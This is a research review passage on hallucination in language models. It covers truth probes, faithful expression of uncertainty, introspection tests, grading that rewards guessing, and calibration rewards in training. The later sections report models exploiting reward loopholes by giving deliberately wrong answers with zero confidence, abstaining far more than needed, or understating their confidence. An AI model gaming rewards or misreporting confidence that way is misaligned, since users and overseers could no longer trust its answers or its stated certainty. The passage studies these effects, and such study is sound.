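Researchers disagree about what such a failure means. Yona and colleagues suspect that the model has no general signal for truth, at least for most of the many obscure facts. Or the model may have one that the probe missed because it learned to detect something easier that went along with truth in the probe's training data, such as how familiar the names in a statement are. The models that Yax and colleagues trained point to a similar problem, since they partly learned to report their consistency instead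 of their correctness.

However, an error detector may not need a general signal for truth. Wrong answers are easier to detect when the fact is missing from the training text altogether. When a model guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, no probe can recover the right date, because the date was never in that text. But the probe only has to detect that the model is guessing, and the spread of the model's answers already shows that.

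Confident errors are hard to tell from right answers. Yona and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that document factual errors made with high internal confidence. One of them, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, by Wang and colleagues, traces failures of hallucination detection to spurious correlations. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training text come from one country, a model may consistently assign that country to everyone with the surname.

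These errors limit how well methods that rely on consistency, such as semantic entropy, can work. The model's activations might still contain information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers, because a model might process a fact it has learned differently from one it has inferred from a surname. Yona and colleagues conclude that such information is often absent from the model's internal states. The failure of the probes tried so far makes that plausible but can't prove it.

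A model may also have stored the right answer but fail to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys? Recall Is the Bottleneck for Parametric Factuality* (2026) takes this position. Some tasks in its benchmark, WikiProfile, give the model the full passage that surrounded a fact in its source, to measure whether the model has encoded the fact. Others give only enough context to make the question unambiguous, reverse the direction of the question, or ask the model to verify an answer instead of producing one. If a model can complete the original passage but can't answer the question without it, the fact is in its weights but the model failed to recall it.

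If many errors are of this kind, better methods could extract more than the conjecture suggests. But recalling a fact when given the right prompt is different from detecting that recall has failed. A model could have the correct birthday stored, produce the same wrong date every time, and show no sign of conflict. Better recall would then raise accuracy without improving discrimination. Yona and colleagues think most of the field's progress so far has been of this sort.

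Yona and colleagues also cite as evidence *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit misbehaviour. By Yona and colleagues' reading, the models learned to confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but this didn't carry over to hallucinations. They take this as a sign that hallucinations are more than bad behaviour, because training can't make a model report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

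Missing information can explain why a model doesn't confess its confident errors, but not why it doesn't confess the rest. Existing signals give most wrong answers lower confidence than most right ones, according to the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collect. A model that confessed whenever its repeated answers disagreed would flag a fair share of its hallucinations, along with some right answers. If confession training brought no improvement even on those hallucinations, part of the failure would lie in reporting, because the model's answers already vary in a way that reveals doubt and its confessions leave that doubt out.

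## Making stated confidence match internal confidence

If a model's repeated answers disagree, it could report that disagreement even when nobody knows which answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a way to measure how well a model's wording reflects this disagreement. Yona and colleagues based their 2026 argument for faithful uncertainty on the same definitions.

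### Confidence, decisiveness and faithfulness

The method splits a reply into assertions and gives each assertion two numbers between 0 and 1. Internal confidence is the agreement score described earlier, one minus the share of sampled answers that contradict the assertion. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion being true, judging only from the wording of the reply. Then

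faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over the assertions in the reply.

Suppose a model says a film came out in 1961 but gives other years in 4 of 10 further answers, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the date without hedging, a reader might think the date 95 per cent likely to be right, which gives the reply a faithfulness score of 1 − (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.65. "It probably came out in 1961" scores close to 1, because a reader might take it to mean 60 per cent. Hedging too much also lowers the score, so wording that left the reader only 20 per cent sure would score 0.6.

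Yona, Aharoni and Geva had another language model, Gemini Ultra, rate the decisiveness of each answer and compare the answer with 20 sampled answers. Even 20 samples give only a rough estimate of confidence, so a true confidence of 0.6 will often come out as 0.5 or 0.7.

Average faithfulness depends on which questions are asked. A model that always sounds certain will score well on easy questions, because its internal confidence is high too. The conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) score corrects for this. It groups answers into ten equal-width confidence bins, averages faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the bins, so that rare low-confidence answers count as much as common high-confidence ones. It excludes replies that decline to answer.

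Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI. With a plain prompt, the models expressed no doubt, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped a little. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a question set covering many obscure people and works. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence.

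### How high uniform hedging can score

They describe 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence. That is the right baseline for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that attaches the same lukewarm hedge to everything does better. If readers give every answer the same probability d, the average gap across evenly spread confidences is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2. For answers with a single claim, this gives:

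| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain (d = 1) | 0.50 |
| Always flat, with readers 95% sure | 0.55 |
| Decisiveness drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "probably" (d = 0.6) | 0.74 |
| Always "possibly" (d = 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Always equal to confidence | 1.00 |

A cMFG of up to 0.75 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

### Asking for better hedges

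*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured 16 models on ten datasets. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

Their own method, MetaFaith, needs no training. A strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's question. The most successful version describes the answering model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and supplies examples of hedging language. To find out which part mattered, they also tested prompts with the examples but without the description. The table gives the prompts' scores on PopQA, with ranges where the two prompt-writing models led to different results.

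| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

They conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial, but the examples alone account for at least half of each gain. No score exceeds 0.75, so the prompts may only have made the models hedge more.

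Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found evidence for this suspicion. To allow for a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where each hedge appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash's hedges, ranked by this average, fell in much the same order on different datasets, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation dropped to 0.39 when they left out sentences with no hedge, so the model was mostly distinguishing hedged sentences from unhedged ones. Adding a MetaFaith-style prompt brought the average confidences behind different hedges closer together in all four models they tried, which means the prompt changed the wording without making the hedges more informative.

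*MetaFaith* also reports that some methods for matching confidence to accuracy badly damage faithfulness, with scores as low as 0.10. That finding is doubtful, because even the worst possible wording can't score below 0.2 if every bin contains answers and each answer makes one claim. Some of the bins were probably empty.

### Training on the model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model instead of the prompt. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

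1. Draw ten answers to a question at random from the model.
2. For each answer, calculate confidence from how many of the other nine contradict it.
3. Look up a hedge for that confidence. The table of hedges, which draws on studies of how people interpret such words, runs from "impossible" (0 to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) and "likely" (0.55 to 0.7) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. Add the hedge, either by having another language model weave it into the sentence or by appending a phrase such as "It is likely."
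5. Train the model on the hedged answers.

The method doesn't require anyone to mark the answers right or wrong, because it teaches the model to describe disagreements among its answers rather than resolve them. Eikema and colleagues used about 5,700 PopQA questions for training and tested three models on 932 others.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge appended |
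|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The 13-billion-parameter model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, where its accuracy was 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points lower than with the plain prompt.

A score of 0.78 is only just above what uniform hedging can achieve, but this model used everything from "impossible" to "certain". Shuffling those hedges among its answers would lower the score to about 0.63, taking the midpoint of each range as the reader's belief. So the hedges follow the model's confidence to some extent.

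The trained model's wording is odd, though. It attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54 per cent of its PopQA answers. In one sample, it replied that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. Low confidence was appropriate, since the model got only about a fifth of these questions right, but a person that unsure would say "I don't know" rather than name a director just to rule him out. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem because they count an answer as right if it contains the correct name anywhere, even after "it is impossible that".

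### Rewarding faithfulness

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores so far. The model writes a numerical confidence after each sentence. Training mainly rewards numbers that are close to the agreement among the model's sampled answers, but also rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. The model also predicts how faithful its numbers will be. Among replies that are more faithful than average, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate. Another language model then turns the numbers into hedges suited to the reader.

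They replaced cMFG with a variant, cMFG*, which averages only over the range of confidence that a model actually uses. The scores are averages over ten datasets:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Full method, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Full method, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

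Much larger models did worse with a MetaFaith prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

(The paper's starting score for Llama, 0.60, is hard to compare with these. Its scores on the ten datasets are identical to two decimal places to those that *MetaFaith* gave for the best simple prompts under the old measure.)

Uniform hedging can score even better under cMFG* if a model's confidence covers a narrow range. For example, when confidence only varies between 0.4 and 1, hedging every answer at 0.7 scores 0.85. But Liu, Caciularu and colleagues also plotted stated against internal confidence on PopQA and found their method about equally effective at all confidence levels, a result uniform hedging couldn't produce.

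A model that always gives the same answer and states it without hedging is perfectly faithful, even if the answer is wrong. Rewarding faithfulness can therefore train a model to vary its answers less instead of describing the variation. Eikema and colleagues checked for this and found that their training hardly changed how often the model gave each answer. But with the reward-based method, Llama's accuracy rose from 31 to 41 per cent, so its answers did change, and some of the gain in faithfulness may have come from that.

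### Is the target within the model's reach?

Yona and colleagues claim that faithful uncertainty is feasible in principle, and the computability theorems do not rule this out. A deployed network has fixed weights, a finite vocabulary and usually a cap on the length of its replies, so it can give only finitely many replies to a prompt. A program could list these replies, calculate the probability of each, use a fixed checker to mark those that contradict a given answer, and add up the probabilities of the marked replies. That calculation always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

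Enumerating every possible reply would take far too long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens, but sampling gives a good approximation. If software draws 20 extra answers, counts the contradictions and attaches the corresponding hedge, the stated confidence will match the model's internal confidence by construction, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the checker. In this sense the problem is already solved, using roughly 20 times the compute of a plain answer.

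Getting the model to do this by itself, in a single reply, is harder. The network may not be able to use a quantity as it writes, even if someone could compute that quantity from the weights. When the model writes "probably", it has calculated probabilities for the next token, but its confidence depends on all the other complete answers it might have given. The Qwen add-ons described earlier could predict the spread of those answers from the question alone in some settings but not in others. Eikema and colleagues had more encouraging results with short factual answers. They trained OLMo 2 13B to predict its confidence as a number from its last layer of activations, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA.

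For long written reasoning, it isn't clear which internal state a model's wording should match. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three measures of confidence to the same reasoning. One used token probabilities, another combined them with hidden states, and the third resampled each step to see whether the model would take it again. On competition mathematics, a small DeepSeek-R1 model had an average confidence of 0.91 by token probabilities but 0.73 by resampling, and its wording can't match both. Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful, whereas Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better.

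### Evidence on introspection

Researchers have also tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models' judgements matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This second result is more relevant to faithful uncertainty because it concerns a model's access to its own probabilities.

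*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it can report its own state better than an outsider with the same information. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own sampling temperature, while other models judged that temperature from the prompt and the sentence. If the other models are just as accurate, the first model may have inferred the temperature from the text.

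*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used a similar control and found that several apparent successes failed it. One of these involved something close to factual confidence. Researchers had given models a false statement that conflicted with a fact they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured from the activations how strongly the model held each belief. Llama 3 70B then predicted, with 46 per cent accuracy, which of three levels its belief in the true answer fell into. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50 per cent, so the model's accuracy doesn't show that it used its internal state to make the prediction.

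Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat this on Claude, so they used four open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported interference with their activations in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their internal state.

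Models' stated confidence is sometimes a weak signal of accuracy. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that in two of eight open models, confidence in a report about such interference predicted whether the report was correct, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), numerical confidence tends to cluster in a narrow high range and agrees only weakly or moderately with a model's token probabilities. Greater capability may not fix this. Lindsey found that detection improved in more capable models, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no such trend across 12 models in how well their self-descriptions predicted their behaviour.

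Models' ability to report uncertainty is weak without training, but the tuning results show that training can improve it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models, which suggests that they already have some usable information about themselves.

Useful hedging may not require introspection in any strong sense. A model could learn to hedge whenever a question concerns an obscure person, and on most such questions this would match its real uncertainty. Yona and colleagues consider this kind of imitation a fundamental scientific risk. The shortcut fails when the model knows an obscure person well, so one could test for it by teaching a model a few obscure facts and checking whether it stops hedging about them. They also raise the problem that hedges in a fixed training set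 go out of date as the model learns more, which the same test would reveal.

### Faithful falsehoods

A faithful model will state an error as certain if it gives the same wrong answer consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions each and drew three further answers to each question. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further answers. The other made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three. Yona and colleagues accept that such errors will remain, but argue that "I am confident" still clearly means that the model would probably give the same answer again.

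A user usually wants to know about the film, though, not the model's next reply. The definition of faithfulness blurs this difference by matching decisiveness, which is the reader's belief that the answer is true, to confidence, which measures how reliably the model repeats it. Setting the two equal misleads the reader unless the model's consistency is also calibrated, and the chat models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were often overconfident.

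Training a model to match its stated confidence to its consistency might discard information. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the models' stated confidence had AUROC values of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among the samples. A model trained to report agreement alone would have been worse at flagging its errors. This is weak evidence because the models made so few errors and the study used only three extra answers per question, but a larger study of obscure facts would be worth doing before developers train models to report only consistency.

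Yona and colleagues respond to the complaint that a hedge only relabels an error by considering a group of answers in which the model has 60 per cent confidence. If the model is calibrated and gives 100 such answers, 60 are right. Hedging gives the reader those 60 along with 40 wrong answers, all marked as doubtful, whereas abstaining withholds everything. Hedging therefore helps a reader who can look the answers up, but not one who can't, because the hedge is the same on all 100 answers and doesn't show which 60 are right. It also doesn't help if software extracts the answer and drops the hedge.

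### How readers take hedges

The benefit also depends on readers interpreting "probably" as the developer intended. Researchers mostly use a language model in place of human readers, and it can interpret hedges poorly. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared several such judges with a survey of the probabilities that people assign to common hedges. The method from the 2024 paper had a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey averages, while their own reached 0.67. Gani and colleagues later reported 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge. Even if a judge matched the averages perfectly, individual readers would still interpret the same word differently, and Liu, Yona and colleagues note that the use of hedges varies between languages and cultures. Stating confidence as a number avoids some of these problems, and in Eikema and colleagues' tests, models learned to use numbers about as easily as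 words.

Users may also prefer answers that sound sure. Yona and colleagues accept that constant hedging is tiresome, but their proposal covers only factual matters and would mark only the doubtful item, such as one date or one line of code. In 83 per cent of cases, human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those produced by simply asking the model to hedge. Judges found the rewritten hedges of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues more helpful than those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 95 per cent of comparisons. Both tests compared one hedged answer with another, so they don't show whether people prefer hedges to flat statements or whether hedges improve their decisions. On decisions, Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that expressions of doubt can reduce overreliance.

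### Deciding when to search

An agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine, can act on its uncertainty instead of only describing it. Yona and colleagues argue that even a model that can look everything up needs to know what it doesn't know. Search gives it access to facts it hasn't stored, but it still has to decide when to search and what to believe if the results conflict with its own answer. They say that current search agents lack this awareness and search too often. Benchmarks that grade only the final answer don't reveal the problem, because an agent that looks up everything can score well.

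A simple rule shows what the signal has to do. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a search costs c on the same scale, the model's own answer has a chance p of being right, and an answer based on a search has a chance r. Searching is worthwhile when

r − p > c

If r is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the agent should search whenever p is below 0.8. Drawing 20 extra answers to estimate p could easily use more resources than the search, so the agent benefits from a signal the model can produce without repeated sampling.

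In this rule, p is the chance that the answer is true, and consistency is only a stand-in for it. An agent that relied on consistency would look up Kalai's birthday if it had produced three different dates. If it had produced the same wrong date, 15 June, every time, it would skip the search that could have corrected the error. If it then came across the right date anyway, it would have reason to distrust the source.

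## How training and grading affect calibration

Under the search rule above, an agent earns no point for a wrong answer but doesn't lose any either. Most benchmarks also work this way, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is a main reason chatbots still hallucinate after post-training.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A model that can search has the same incentive to guess when its search fails, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

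A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64 points and the first scores 60, although the second has made 36 false statements and the first has made none.

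Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repair). Nine grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few extra hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

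In a 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala called his work with Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical", so it doesn't show how much hallucination the benchmarks cause. Developers also use right-or-wrong marks as a reward in training, and other researchers have measured how that affects a model's confidence.

### A stated price for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

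p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

If the threshold t is 0.75, the penalty is 3. On average, a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and abstaining have the same average score. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

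The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, as have some Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions also state the confidence threshold, t, and that mainstream benchmarks adopt this rule. A hidden penalty favours bold models when it is small and cautious ones when it is large. If every question states its threshold, the best policy is always to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t, which they call behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, and if it can't meet the threshold with an exact date, it might still do so with "sometime in autumn".

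The rule rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model got 45 of 60 right at confidence 0.9 and 20 of 40 right at confidence 0.5. With a penalty of 2, it should answer only the first group, which scores 45 − 2 × 15 = 15 points. A model with a constant confidence of 0.65 would abstain throughout and score 0, despite its perfect calibration. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8. The first model still answers the 60 questions, because it is overconfident about them, and scores −15.

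According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, calls for "open rubrics", which tell the model how its answers will be scored. Some evaluations have moved toward discouraging guesses and others toward encouraging them. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which matches the rule with t set to 0.5, while Epoch AI now tells models not to abstain on SimpleQA Verified. A developer can also state the payoffs when prompting a trained model, as *I-CALM* does.

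### Rewards that make honesty pay

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, software scores each reply, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly reward a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c².

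The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so on its own it rewards honest confidence, and the combined reward does too. For an answer with a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − q) × c²

= q² − (c − q)²

The second term is zero only when c equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then q², which increases with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

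This reward and the threshold rule are closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, treat a model that states confidence c as one that would answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it. Averaging the threshold rule's scores over all values of t then gives a reward for stated confidence, and different weights on the thresholds give different rewards. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average for a right answer is

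∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and the average for a wrong one is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model that maximises it is preparing for a test with an unknown threshold, where low thresholds are more likely than high ones.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets it had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

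| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

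The right-or-wrong reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. It gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9. The reward didn't depend on stated confidence, so training didn't correct it. The base model's stated confidence was already poor. The good calibration of base models described earlier concerned the spread of their answers, not the numbers they state. Training on human preferences can raise confidence more directly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to replies that state high confidence.

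Adding the Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. Prompting the model trained without the penalty to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results varied widely across the other sets, which the averages don't show. On CommonsenseQA, where both trained models answered about 91 per cent of questions correctly, the overconfident model had the better ECE (0.09 against 0.30) because its uniformly high confidence happened to suit easy questions. But its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for the model trained with the penalty.

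SimpleQA, the original version of the benchmark of obscure facts described earlier, was much harder. Asked who won a 2018 oceanography prize, both models answered wrongly, but the one trained on right-or-wrong marks gave a confidence of 100, while the one trained with the penalty gave 0.25. Over the whole set, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.88 to 0.34 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60. Yet the penalty-trained model was right only 12 per cent of the time, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.12 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.11, better than the model's 0.24. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.52, barely better than chance.

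### Training the confidence alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used negative log loss as the reward. The model, Llama 3 8B in the main tests, answered a trivia question and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward affected only the second step, so training did not push the model to change its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. The table compares its stated confidence before and after training on TriviaQA.

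| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among repeated answers did (0.86 against 0.82). So a model trained on correctness can learn information that agreement doesn't capture. Some of that information may be specific to trivia, since much of the advantage disappeared on medical questions. On CommonsenseQA, training improved discrimination but not calibration.

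After training on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 3B also ranked its answers well by confidence on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its confidence values were inaccurate, with an ECE of 0.15. A developer could correct the values by recalibrating on answers marked right or wrong, but recalibration would not fix poor discrimination between right and wrong answers.

### When a wrong answer pays

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting confidence 0. Under a Brier penalty with no reward for correctness, a model that reports its true probability q of being right has an expected reward of −q(1 − q). This reaches its maximum of zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

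Combining the two rewards removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer only if the calibration penalty isn't too strong. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest answer has an expected reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 has a reward of zero, so it is the better choice on hard questions. The same happens with a logarithmic penalty added to the right-or-wrong reward whenever q is below about 0.65.

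Tan and colleagues tested whether models find this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy on questions of different difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
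| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the model gave up most readily on hard questions, sometimes replying "Unknown" with confidence 0. This reply is effectively an abstention, and under the doubled penalty, abstaining is the right policy when the chance of being correct is below one half. But the model gave up more often than this policy requires. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled and the logarithmic penalties reduced accuracy to zero, even on the easy questions, which the model could otherwise answer about half the time.

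The loophole doesn't always matter in practice. The same two rewards did little harm on another set of mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues saw no collapse with a logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues also found that a small enough logarithmic penalty is safe if confidence can't reach 0 or 1. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by not using their reward to train the answer.

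### Better calibration without better discrimination

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) builds on the reward of Damani and colleagues. It has the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. The reward subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six other datasets, including trivia and obscure facts. The table compares the two methods on those datasets.

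| Model | ECE, earlier method | ECE, new method | AUROC, earlier method | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Accuracy was also about one percentage point higher in each case. Calibration improved for all three models, but discrimination hardly changed.

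The extra penalties may explain this, because they make it best for a model to state a confidence below its true chance of being right, instead of the true chance itself. If both penalties have weight 1, a model with an even chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.4. These models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their stated confidence overall reduces calibration error even if they are no better at recognising which answers are wrong. It would worsen calibration where a model is already well calibrated or underconfident.

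### Learning to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with a three-level reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training with the right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, as the grading argument predicts, while the three-level reward preserved it.

The same three rewards can also make a model abstain far too much. *KARL* (2026) traces this to a common training method that draws several replies to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model answers a hard question wrongly seven times and abstains once, the abstention scores highest and becomes more likely. Early in training, groups like this can outweigh those in which a right answer beats abstaining. If the model comes to abstain in every reply to a question, all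 the replies have the same score, and it learns nothing more from that question.

Changing the penalty doesn't help in such groups, because the method usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so the threshold that the penalty was meant to convey doesn't affect what the model learns from that question.

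Training a single model to respect many thresholds has also proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the rule of Kalai and colleagues into its training prompts, stating the threshold and penalty for each problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), models trained this way did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 paper proposes a method to solve this problem.

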